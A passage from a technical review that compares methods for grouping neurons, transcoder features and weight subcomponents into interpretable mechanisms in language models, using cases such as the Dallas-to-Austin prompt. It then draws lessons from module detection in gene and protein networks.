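Bushnaq and colleagues found that subcomponents were usually interpretable without their clustering method and used it "only rarely". In their study of how the model closes the bracket in "< u , v >", two components appear among the 158 subcomponents they traced. One groups a subcomponent of layer 1's value matrix with two from layer 2's, and all three are important mainly on left angle brackets. The other has four members, at least two of them in layer 2's value matrix, which respond to opening brackets, opening quotation marks and the beginnings of links.

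The first is a plausible example of a component that crosses layers. Its three traced members pick up the same bracket at the same position, and each layer's attention can then carry that information forward. But it covers only a small part of the mechanism. It leaves out the query subcomponents that search for an opening bracket, the output subcomponents that deliver the information and the MLP subcomponents that finally promote ">". Even in layer 1's value matrix, two other subcomponents that specialise in angle brackets are not among the members Bushnaq and colleagues list.

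Their evidence for interpretability concerns single subcomponents. They showed a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. With importances rounded at 0.1, subcomponents did about as well as transcoder features trained in the usual way. The test measures how consistent a subcomponent's inputs are. We can give a subcomponent a clear label, such as "active on conjunctions", without knowing what it contributes to the output.

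Labels for single subcomponents can be inadequate. For example, one query subcomponent in layer 1 responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes before the verb. Bushnaq and colleagues could explain this only by examining the two key subcomponents it interacts with, one of which responds to "it" and the other mainly to "there".

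The size of the graphs is a stronger argument for grouping. The fuller of Bushnaq and colleagues' two graphs for "The princess lost her crown" contains 150 subcomponents, and they did not attempt to understand all of it. Having interpretable labels for most of the subcomponents was evidently not enough to make the whole graph easy to understand. Of the 150, 95 also appear at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost his crown". Two nearly identical sentences are too few to show that sets like this recur in many prompts, but if they do, a researcher could study each set once instead of tracing its members again for each prompt.

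Bushnaq and colleagues tested the groups by repeating the decomposition with different random seeds and matching each subcomponent and component in one run to the most similar one in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.283 for rank-one subcomponents and 0.318 for components. If the subcomponents were arbitrary fragments of stable components, as on the output side of the toy network, clustering them should have raised the similarity much more. The small gain could mean that the components are poor, that most of them contain only one subcomponent, or that a network has many equally valid decompositions, a possibility the researchers take seriously.

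Mayner's interventions are more encouraging, since removing coactivation clusters impaired bracket closing and pronoun choice the most. However, each test removes or keeps all the selected clusters at once, so redrawing the boundaries between them would not change the result. Mayner also set the number of clusters directly, so the interventions don't test the choice of $\alpha$. The 1,024 clusters cover nearly 10,000 subcomponents, an average of about ten per cluster.

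The case studies in the VPD paper needed few components because they followed a handful of pathways by hand. The whole model can't be described that way, so grouping is still necessary, but current methods are too coarse. For example, the query subcomponent that helps layer 1 attend to recent word-pieces also works with a different key subcomponent to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks. That key is important at only 16 percent of positions, so a method that assigns each subcomponent to only one component will probably group the query with its constant partner and leave the punctuation mechanism incomplete.

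## Grouping features in language-model circuits

In models too large for weight decomposition, researchers usually group the transcoder features or neurons that are active on a single prompt. This makes the task smaller because most units are inactive and every link between the active ones has a definite strength. But a group found on one prompt may not exist on the next. Much of this work uses variants of one sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku gets to "Austin" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital.

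### From a prompt to an attribution graph

An attribution graph records how much the active units on one prompt contribute to one another and to the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it from the corrected transcoder model that they use to study single prompts. The graph has four kinds of node:

- the word-pieces of the prompt;
- the active features, with a separate node for each position where a feature is active;
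- error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct;
- the candidate outputs, such as "Austin".

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The factor $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether they stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads. Because the corrected model holds attention and normalisation fixed, these routes are linear, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the activation threshold.

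About a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source, the total influence of every node on every other is

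$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

The first term counts direct edges, the second counts paths of two edges, and so on. Suppose "Austin" receives an input of 6 from a "Texas" feature, 3 from a "say a capital" feature and 1 directly from the word "Dallas". The "Texas" feature receives 8 from "Dallas" and 2 from an error node. The direct influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 0.1, and the path through "Texas" adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, for a total of 0.58.

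The procedure ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for about 80 percent of that influence. It then keeps the edges responsible for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Because the ranking uses absolute values, a node that strongly suppresses "Austin" ranks as high as one that strongly promotes it.

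### Supernodes made by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, many of them between features that do almost the same thing. Researchers therefore group nodes into supernodes. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues made supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". A shortcut also runs from "Dallas" to the answer.

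The researchers settled on the groups before testing them. Suppressing the "Dallas" supernode weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

To draw one edge between two supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues average over the members of the target group $T$:

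$$E_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{t\in T} f_t \sum_{s\in S} N_{ts}}{\sum_{t\in T} f_t}$$

Here $f_t$ is the fraction of a member's input that comes from outside its group. A member that gets most of its input from within the group therefore has little effect on the average.

Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes by different criteria, depending on the claim they want to make. They sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes features with similar effects on the output, and sometimes features with similar edges. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering by decoder vectors and by the graph's adjacency matrix, but found that no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. They didn't measure how good their manual groupings were, and left readers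 to judge.

Manual grouping is also slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that it takes one to two researcher-hours per graph. The result may not be worth the effort, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other research teams have found the intermediate "Texas" step in Gemma-2-2B, according to a 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. They describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", which show how a model handled one prompt but do not directly reveal its general method. They suggest merging graphs from many prompts to find such methods. This would require feature groups that stay the same from one prompt to the next.

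### Clustering by causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process, from building the graph to labelling the groups. It uses the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although the method would also accept features. For each prompt, it computes two lists of numbers for each neuron. The input attribution measures how much of the neuron's activation comes from each word-piece of the prompt, and the output contribution measures how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each likely next word.

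These lists cover more than the position where the neuron is active. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding word-pieces were enough to explain neurons well only in the first three layers.

The similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,p_c\,q_c}{p_c+q_c}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose graphs contain both neurons. On prompt $c$, $p_c$ is the cosine similarity of their input attributions and $q_c$ that of their output contributions, with negative values set to zero. If the neurons never appear in the same graph, $S_{ij}$ is 0.

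The fraction is a harmonic mean, which is high only if both similarities are high. For $p_c = 0.9$ and $q_c = 0.1$ it is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. Two neurons that respond to "Dallas" but have opposite effects on "Austin" score 0. Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into clusters, and the researcher chooses how many.

Arora and colleagues compared this method with standard algorithms applied directly to the joined-up lists. The algorithms included k-means and Ward clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. The table shows the results for 64 clusters on a set of questions about state capitals. Size variation is the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score compares a neuron's similarity to its own cluster with its similarity to the nearest other cluster, on a scale from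 −1 to 1.

| Method | Size variation | Silhouette | Pairs within a cluster with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| k-means | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
| Ordinary spectral clustering | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

ADAG scores best on every measure, but the comparison favours it. The silhouette score uses cosine similarity between the same profiles that ADAG clusters, and the harmonic mean is designed to separate opposite effects. The other methods also largely failed to divide the neurons. A size variation of 7.12 with 64 clusters means that at least about 80 percent of the neurons were in a single cluster.

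ADAG's silhouette score of 0.19 is low, and with 16 clusters it was 0.07, so many neurons fit a neighbouring cluster almost as well as their own. A variant that used a plain average and a different form of the Laplacian scored 0.27, but its clusters were less even and it had more opposite pairs. ADAG's clusters are better seen as a convenient division of the neurons than as clearly separate groups.

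The interventions are more persuasive. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent on the Dallas prompt. Setting the neurons in the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Removing the cluster for the first word of a capital's name made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 percent. Removing a cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4 percent. Most of the other clusters had little effect when removed alone, so they serve as a rough control. In a separate case study, weakening or strengthening particular clusters changed how often the model gave harmful medical advice.

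The "Dallas Texas" label also points to a weakness of the similarity formula. A neuron that detects "Dallas" and a later one that represents Texas both get their activation from the word "Dallas", and both promote "Austin", so their profiles can be nearly identical even though the first feeds into the second. ADAG can therefore usefully join units from successive layers into one mechanism, but doing so may hide the intermediate step that Lindsey and colleagues were looking for.

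Averaging only over shared prompts also ignores how often two neurons appear together. A pair that appears together in one graph out of fifty gets the same score as a pair that appears together in all fifty, if both pairs are equally similar in the graphs they share. Neurons specific to Texas probably appear in few of the graphs, so their grouping may depend on a handful of prompts.

Arora and colleagues also had a language model describe groups that people had already made for the Dallas prompt. A second model used each description to predict the group's profile. For input attributions, the predictions correlated about equally well with the true values whether an expert or the model had written the description (0.78 and 0.77). For output contributions, the model's descriptions did better, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.65 for the expert's. But the model's score is for the best of 20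 attempts, so the comparison with the expert isn't fair.

### Letting a language model sort the descriptions

Patel and colleagues asked how simple an automatic method could be. They start from a pruned attribution graph of per-layer transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from five texts on which it is active and from the words it promotes or suppresses. The grouping then has three steps:

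1. The model receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, the prompt and Gemma's three likeliest answers. It proposes named supernodes and may leave features out.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and rarely creates a new supernode.
3. It drops irrelevant supernodes, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

A heavily pruned graph of about 80 nodes costs 3 to 6 cents, and one with about 585 nodes costs around 60 cents. The model isn't given a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges. Influence depends on the edges, but it only determines which features the model gets and in what order.

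Patel and colleagues compared the results with existing human annotations of 15 graphs. They generated a description of each supernode and gave a language model two tests. In the first, the model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the supernode. In the second, it had to pick the five texts out of ten on which a feature of the supernode was active.

| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts | Features per group |
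|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Language model, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The language model's large lead on the first test is probably misleading. The model sorted the features by their descriptions, and the test measured whether those descriptions fit together. A person who grouped two features because they have the same edges would lose points if their descriptions differed. The test's wrong options were also drawn from ungrouped features. When all features are included, these are mostly ones the model had marked as irrelevant, which makes them easier to reject. The human and automatic groupings scored about the same on the second test, which uses actual texts and is less circular.

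Patel and colleagues then wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. It missed relevant features in two of the other three, and the pruned graph for the third contained none. This is a good result, but a person or GPT-5 mini can infer from the phrase "the state containing Dallas" that Texas is the step to look for. The test also checks only whether the supernode exists, not whether it contains the right features. Interventions support the groups, since suppressing the intermediate supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raised it.

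The low cost of annotation makes it practical to search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, had a language model select ten, and found two of the ten worth reporting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Supernodes about rivers were active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River". The model may have been planning to name a river.

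### Grouping by responses to related prompts

A feature's activation on a single prompt can be ambiguous. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which could mean that it detects the word "is" or prepares the next word. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, resolve such cases with four or five related sentences, called probes, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". On the probes, this feature also peaks on "the" and "as", usually leading up to the word "capital", so they label it "Say (capital)".

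Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules to assign every feature a role. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80 percent of the probes counts as a detector for that word. A feature that peaks mainly on function words and is in layer 7 or later counts as a "say X" feature. Other rules cover features that respond to a family of related words and features whose activity is spread over the whole sentence. Features with the same role and name then form a supernode. The rules make every assignment easy to trace, but Birardi and Paulo set the thresholds by hand on pilot examples and didn't measure how much the groups depend on those thresholds. The rules also rely on a list of English function words and don't transfer cleanly to French.

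For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes. These supernodes carried about 53 percent of the influence from the input words to the output. A human annotation of the same prompt placed 21 features in five supernodes, which carried 30 percent. The automatic groups contain nearly 22 times as many features, so it is unsurprising that they carried more of the influence.

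For their main test, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about each of the other 49 states, suppressed the features for that state and amplified features from the Dallas graph. If the features are grouped correctly, the model should then answer "Austin".

| Source of the amplified features | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 40 of 49 |
| Human supernodes | 38 of 49 |
| Most influential features | at most 6 of 49 |
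| Random features, matched for number and layer | 0 of 49 |

The automatic groups' two extra successes are not a meaningful lead over human supernodes. The comparison also covers only half of each swap. No human annotations exist for the other 49 states, so probe prompting supplied the suppressed features in both cases. But both methods clearly beat the controls. The most influential features did badly even when they had more total influence than the automatic groups, so selecting features by concept matters.

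The method succeeded in 72.8 percent of the 2,450 swaps between different states, compared with 0.7 percent for random features. Its success rate was 77.8 percent for book authors, 41.7 percent for company founders and 18.9 percent for painters' first names.

These figures count a swap as successful if any combination of city, state and capital features worked at any of the strengths tried. A swap can succeed just by amplifying features that directly promote "Austin", so success doesn't show that the model uses the groups in the sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The combinations do provide some evidence for the boundaries between groups, because leaving out the features for the original entity, such as the city, raised the success rate by 14 to 33 percentage points.

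### Connected components in Gemma

Deng and colleagues use correlations instead of attribution graphs. They apply their correlation rule for adjacent layers, with its threshold of 0.9, to sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. They include only features that are among the five most active at some position, and remove those active on more than one percent of word-pieces in a large corpus. Each connected component, a set of features that can all be reached from one another by following links, then becomes a group, so they don't need a clustering algorithm to divide it further.

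With this method, a single accidental link is enough to merge two unrelated groups, which is presumably why the threshold has to be so high. A mechanism that skips a layer can also be split into separate groups, because the graph has no links between non-adjacent layers.

Deng and colleagues tested the groups on questions that combine a concept with a relation, such as China and its capital. They removed the group for one part of the question and amplified a group from another question. If they replaced the "China" group with the "Nigeria" group, for example, the model should answer "Abuja". The table shows how often the model gave the new answer.

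| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Although the average for verbs doesn't show it, steering the model towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle these relations better than the features they used. On country facts, the single most important feature accounted for much of the effect, with success rates of 83 percent for concepts, 83 percent for relations and 75 percent for both, but whole groups did better.

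The groups were also fairly specific on country facts. Removing them left accuracy at 100 percent on other country facts and on verbs, and reduced it to 93 percent on translation. Removing the verb groups reduced accuracy on every task to between 63 and 73 percent.

The method extracts components automatically, but Deng and colleagues chose by hand which ones represented which concept. For country facts, they picked components whose removal changed the answers in a sensible way, so they used interventions both to select the groups and to test them. This is less of a concern because they worded the questions differently in the final test. When they tried the method on translation with transcoder features, only about 27 percent of steering attempts succeeded, so it may not transfer easily to attribution graphs.

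### Communities in wider feature graphs

Standard community detection can also run on a graph built from a large sample of text. In an informal study posted on an online forum, a researcher did this for sparse autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma-2-27B. The researcher predicted each feature's activation from those of other features, using a regression that keeps only a few predictors. The links that appeared in all 30 repetitions connected 227 features.

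Some small components were separate from the rest of the graph and looked coherent, including one for possessive pronouns and one for negations. The largest component, with 98 features, had to be divided by community detection, and many of the resulting communities included a feature that didn't fit the theme. Some communities were catch-alls for technical terms, legal language and formatting.

One would expect this difference because the small components have no links between them, so their boundaries come from the data. Inside the large component, the algorithm must divide linked features, and many divisions may be almost equally good. But the researcher judged coherence by eye, and 227 features are a tiny part of a dictionary of about 131,000.

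Deng and Jin reported a more favourable result in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026). They built a coactivation network for each MLP layer of two Gemma 3 models and found that the communities the Leiden algorithm detected had interpretable meanings. Both studies grouped features one layer at a time, so neither shows that community detection can find the path from Dallas to Austin.

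*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) combines the two kinds of graph. It arranges features into a hierarchy of concepts, then makes a graph of links between two adjacent layers readable by collapsing parts of the hierarchy into supernodes. However, it doesn't collapse a group if an important active link connects members of that group. Such a rule could keep "Dallas" and "Texas" apart in the Dallas prompt even if their features seemed closely related. The paper evaluates its graphs mainly by whether they reflect the chapters of a biology textbook, which tests how well they capture topics more than how well they capture mechanisms.

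### Edges, prompts and the number of groups

The methods that researchers have tested by intervention differ in three ways that matter to anyone choosing between them.

| Method | Edges between units | Prompts behind a group | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernodes made by hand | used for some groups | one | researcher decides |
| ADAG | not used for grouping | a set of related prompts | researcher decides |
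| Language-model annotation | not used for grouping | one | language model decides |
| Probe prompting | not used for grouping | one, plus four or five probes | follows from hand-set rules |
| Connected components | correlation links only | one, then compared across prompts | follows from a hand-set threshold |

None of the four automatic methods groups units by the attribution edges between them. ADAG comes closest, because its profiles summarise all the paths from the input to a neuron and from the neuron to the output, but they omit which neurons the paths pass through. The edges are the main thing an attribution graph adds to a list of active features, so these methods leave out much of the information that makes the graph worth building.

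Deng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that groups hold across prompts. Their most important groups for China were identical whether the question was about its capital or its currency, and the groups for "language" from questions about China and Nigeria differed by only a few links. ADAG makes one set of clusters for all its prompts, so its groups are the same by design, which doesn't show that they should be. Patel and colleagues annotate each prompt separately, so supernodes labeled "Texas" in two prompts may have few features in common.

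Every method involves choosing the number of groups, directly or indirectly. ADAG used 64 clusters in the analysis of capitals and 20 in the study of medical advice. When a language model does the grouping, the number depends on the model's instructions. It produced an average of 8.3 supernodes per graph with the final clean-up step and 11.1 without it. In the other two methods, the thresholds indirectly determine the number of groups.

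### When ignoring the edges does no harm

Patel and colleagues' method grouped features without using edges and scored at least as well as human annotators. The scores measure whether features in a group have related meanings, so they would be just as high if no member of the group affected any other, or if half of the members promoted "Austin" and the other half suppressed it. The results therefore show that a language model can replace people in collecting features with related meanings, but not that edges are unnecessary for grouping or that the method's groups or the annotators' groups follow the mechanisms of the model being studied.

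The Dallas prompt also makes edges seem less useful than they may be elsewhere. Features about Texas mostly do what a reader would expect, so grouping features by meaning gives similar results to grouping them by function. This explains why the 97 supernodes could influence the answers even though no one had checked their edges.

In arithmetic, features with related meanings can more easily have different functions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path computes the final digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the first path but mostly spared the estimate, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. A supernode called "numbers" would be easy to interpret but would combine paths with different functions. Patel and colleagues found that their method's labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known structure.

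Sorting features by their descriptions would probably also miss some that belong in a group. Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in their "Michael Jordan" supernode because it had a relevant role on that prompt, although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Deng and colleagues found that none of the groups from their prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain.

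Human annotation is a weak standard here as well. The people who made the supernodes used different criteria for different groups, and there is no independent record of the correct grouping. An automatic method that matches their supernodes may have reproduced their reliance on what the features mean, along with what they got right.

Language-model annotation costs a few cents per graph and is still a good way to get a first draft. The next step should be to check the draft against the graph's edges. If members of a supernode have different inputs or opposite effects on later nodes, the group probably needs splitting. If one member mainly drives another, the group may contain two steps of a computation, as ADAG's "Dallas Texas" cluster seems to. Two supernodes with different names but nearly the same incoming and outgoing edges may be worth merging.

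## What gene and protein networks show about modules and function

Biologists have clustered networks for decades, and they can often compare the clusters with independent evidence. In their networks, a node is a gene or the protein it encodes. A link may mean that two proteins bind to each other, that one gene switches another on or off, or only that two genes tend to be active together. A module is a set of genes or proteins with a distinct function, and biologists usually look for modules among densely linked clusters.

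### A blind test of 75 methods

*Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases* (Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues, 2019) reports on the Disease Module Identification Challenge, part of the DREAM series of open competitions in biomedical research. More than 400 people searched for modules in six human networks. The organisers replaced the gene names with random numbers, so the teams had only the links to work with. Perrin, Zuccon and colleagues, who entered the competition, list the networks' sizes in *Recursive module extraction using Louvain and PageRank* (2018).

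| Network | What a link means | Genes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRING | two proteins bind or have related functions | 17,397 | 2,232,405 |
| InWeb | two proteins bind | 12,420 | 397,309 |
| OmniPath | one protein sends a signal to another | 5,254 | 21,826 |
| Co-expression | two genes are active in the same tissue samples | 12,588 | 1,000,000 |
| Cancer | the same cancer cells depend on both genes | 14,679 | 1,000,000 |
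| Homology | two genes have a similar evolutionary history | 10,405 | 4,223,606 |

Each submitted module had to contain 3 to 100 genes, and modules could not share genes. The organisers scored the modules using 180 genome-wide association studies, which search many people's DNA for variants that accompany a disease or a trait such as height. A module earned a point if its genes, taken together, had stronger associations with at least one trait than the other genes in the network. Teams could practise on 76 of the studies, and the other 104 decided the final ranking.

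Association studies use entirely different data from the networks, so they are a good independent check, though an indirect one. The test adds up the scores of all the genes in a module, so three of the most strongly associated genes in the network would probably make a module of 25 significant even if the other 22 were ordinary. A point therefore means that a module is relevant to a trait, but its genes may not all work together.

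The final round included 42 methods that clustered one network at a time. The best found 60 trait-associated modules across the six networks, the rest of the top five found at least 55, and no other method found more than 50. The winning team measured the distance between genes by how random walks spread from them, then applied spectral clustering. The runner-up maximised modularity with an adjustable resolution, and the third-placed team used random walks differently from the winner. No family of algorithms was clearly better than the rest, and much depended on details such as how a team controlled the size of its modules. A popular method in gene research, based on hierarchical clustering, was not competitive.

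Methods with similar scores often found different modules. Only 46 percent of the trait-associated modules had a good match from another method in the same network, even when a small module inside a larger one counted as a match. Across different networks, the figure was 17 percent. The number of modules per network also varied by method, from 16 to 1,552. Neither the number of modules nor their size predicted the score. Choobdar and colleagues conclude that a network has no single best level of detail, and they advise using several methods and keeping their results separate. A consensus of 21 methods scored higher than every individual method, but a consensus of fewer methods did worse.

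Modularity was a weak guide to biological relevance. Its correlation with the challenge score was 0.45, so modularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores. Choosing the method with the highest modularity would probably have given an above-average score, but could easily have missed the best method.

Results also varied between runs of the same method. Perrin and colleagues ran Louvain repeatedly, splitting any module that was too large, and came twelfth with 44 trait-associated modules. They later ran the method 100 times on each network and found large differences even between runs with the same settings. The best run for each network would have given 81 trait-associated modules in total, well above the winning score, but nobody could have identified those runs without the association studies.

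In another part of the challenge, teams had to find one set of modules using all six networks. None of the 33 methods did significantly better than the best single-network method, and the organisers declared no winner. The highest-scoring team had merged only the two most similar networks, STRING and InWeb. Choobdar and colleagues suggest that the other networks may have been too different to combine.

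### Modules without clusters in the fly embryo

The gap genes of the fruit fly *Drosophila* show that modules can share genes, contrary to what the DREAM rules assumed. These genes divide the early embryo into broad regions along its length. They encode proteins that switch other genes on or off, and the four main ones, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*, mostly repress one another. Bicoid and Caudal, two maternal proteins whose amounts vary from head to tail, also affect them. According to *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network* (Verd, Monk and Jaeger, 2019), this network is too small and too densely connected to have structural clusters.

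Verd and colleagues looked for modules in a mathematical model of the network. The model covers the middle of the embryo, from 35 to 75 percent of the way from head to tail. In each cell nucleus, the concentration $g_a$ of the protein from gap gene $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dg_a}{dt} = R_a\,\phi\Big(\sum_b W_{ba}\,g_b + \sum_m E_{ma}\,g_m + h_a\Big) - \lambda_a g_a$$

The weight $W_{ba}$ is the effect of gap gene $b$ on gene $a$, and is negative if $b$ represses $a$. $E_{ma}$ is the effect of maternal protein $m$, and $h_a$ sets the gene's activity without other influences. The function $\phi$ squashes the sum to a value between 0 and 1, $R_a$ is the maximum rate of production, and $\lambda_a$ is the rate of decay. Researchers had fitted these numbers to measured protein levels.

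Verd and colleagues then removed one gene at a time from the model and checked how much the behaviour of each nucleus changed. In each region, one of the four genes was unnecessary.

| Region, measured from the head | Unnecessary gene | Genes that remain | Borders between areas of gene activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *knirps* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* | stay in place |
| 49–59% | *giant* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* | stay in place up to 52%, move beyond it |
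| 61–75% | *hunchback* | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* | move towards the head |

The three subnetworks have the same wiring, known as an AC/DC circuit. Each has three genes that repress one another in a ring, which can make the circuit oscillate. Two of the genes also strongly repress each other, which can make the circuit work as a switch. The circuit's behaviour depends on the strength of the links and on the maternal proteins.

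Verd and colleagues ran each subnetwork without the fourth gene to check that it was sufficient. The subnetworks closely reproduced the full model's behaviour from 35 to 63 percent. Beyond 63 percent the third one failed, possibly because it has to work with a fourth subnetwork that lies mostly outside the modelled region. So the evidence is good for the first two subnetworks but incomplete for the third. Verd and colleagues also removed the genes in a model rather than in embryos, although the model agrees with a large body of experiments.

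Every pair of these genes occurs together in at least one subnetwork, and *Krüppel* is in all three. Any division of the four genes into separate groups would therefore split at least one module. Algorithms that allow overlapping groups could avoid this. But the wiring diagram is the same throughout the embryo, so the links alone don't show where each subnetwork is active.

The subnetworks can also respond differently to a change in a link they share. The first and second both include the repression of *hunchback* by *Krüppel*. In the model, strengthening this repression moved the point where the second subnetwork changes its behaviour, and eventually removed that point. The first subnetwork kept its borders in place and changed only when another link also became stronger. This may help explain why the border between the two kinds of behaviour is at about 40 percent in a related fly, *Megaselia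 abdita*, and at 52 percent in *Drosophila*.

### How far two functions can overlap

The gap genes might be a special case, so it helps to look at many circuits. Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues (2017), in *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits*, searched all 1,200 ways of wiring two genes in a simulated row of 33 cells. One of the genes could signal to neighbouring cells. They looked for lateral induction, where activity spreads from cell to cell, and lateral inhibition, where neighbouring cells settle into opposite states. They tried ten million settings for each wiring and found that 584 wirings could perform induction, 632 could perform inhibition, and 258 could do either.

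In most of these 258 wirings, switching functions might require changing the links' strength. Jiménez and colleagues therefore kept the links fixed and raised only the background activity of one gene, as might happen in a different tissue. This was enough to switch from one function to the other in 72 wirings.

These circuits were either hybrid or emergent. A hybrid circuit contains two simpler circuits, each of which can perform one function alone. An emergent circuit can't be divided in this way. One emergent circuit with four links contains a two-link circuit that performs inhibition, but needs all four links for induction. Removing either of the two extra links should therefore stop only induction, while removing either link in the two-link circuit should stop both functions. Emergent circuits were as tolerant of changes in their settings as hybrid ones, so there is no obvious reason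 to expect them to be rarer in nature.

In each of the 72 circuits, both functions depend on both genes. None of the circuits therefore has two completely separate sets of parts, which is how later accounts, including that of Verd and colleagues, describe the hybrid end of this range. Jiménez and colleagues include that case in their theoretical spectrum, but the screen can't be used to estimate how common it is. The screen does show that two functions that share all their genes can sometimes be taken apart and sometimes can't.

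Larger surveys have found that a circuit's function is hard to predict from its wiring alone. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* covers nearly 17 million three-gene circuits with 104 different wirings. Every wiring could perform at least 12 functions, and 93 of them could perform more than a hundred. These totals are high because the survey counts each pattern of stable gene activity as a function. But *UNified FramewOrk for reguLatory Dynamics (UNFOLD)*, a 2026 study that sorts behaviour into only 20 types, still found that three-gene networks could each produce between 2 and 17 of them.

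### Dynamical modules

In *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* (2021), Jaeger and Monk propose first defining modules by what a system does and then asking which parts are responsible. They define a dynamical module as a distinguishable and partly independent behaviour that stays recognisable in a range of contexts. Several modules can use the same genes, as in the gap gene network.

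Jaeger and Monk find the usual alternatives insufficient. Disabling genes identifies the parts a function needs but seldom shows how those parts work together. Grouping genes whose activity rises and falls together misses more complicated relations, especially those that involve feedback.

The most exact way to find dynamical modules applies to Boolean networks, which treat each gene as either on or off and update it by logical rules. Such a network eventually settles into an attractor, which is either a fixed state or a repeating cycle of states. Irons and Monk (2007), in *Identifying dynamical modules from genetic regulatory systems*, compare the attractors in three main steps:

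1. Find all the attractors.
2. For different sets of genes, record the order in which their states change in each attractor, ignoring how long each state lasts. Look for patterns that can't include another gene without occurring in fewer attractors.
3. Arrange the patterns from those shared by many attractors to those found in only one. At each level, keep the part that the more widely shared patterns don't already contain. These parts are the modules.

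Further rules deal with patterns that overlap or cycle out of step. In one example with six genes and four attractors, two genes behave the same way in three attractors and differently in the fourth, so their shared behaviour is a module. The method finds six modules in all. It needs only the attractors, and the wiring diagram is optional.

Finding modules by comparing attractors requires a network with more than one. Jaeger and Monk describe how Irons found them in a model of yeast cell division whose only attractor is the normal cycle. Irons held certain regulators fixed, which stopped the cycle at the checkpoints where a cell waits for a step to finish. This produced additional attractors, and comparing them gave 13 modules. The modules also showed which genes were redundant, and a model reduced to four components still reproduced the cycle.

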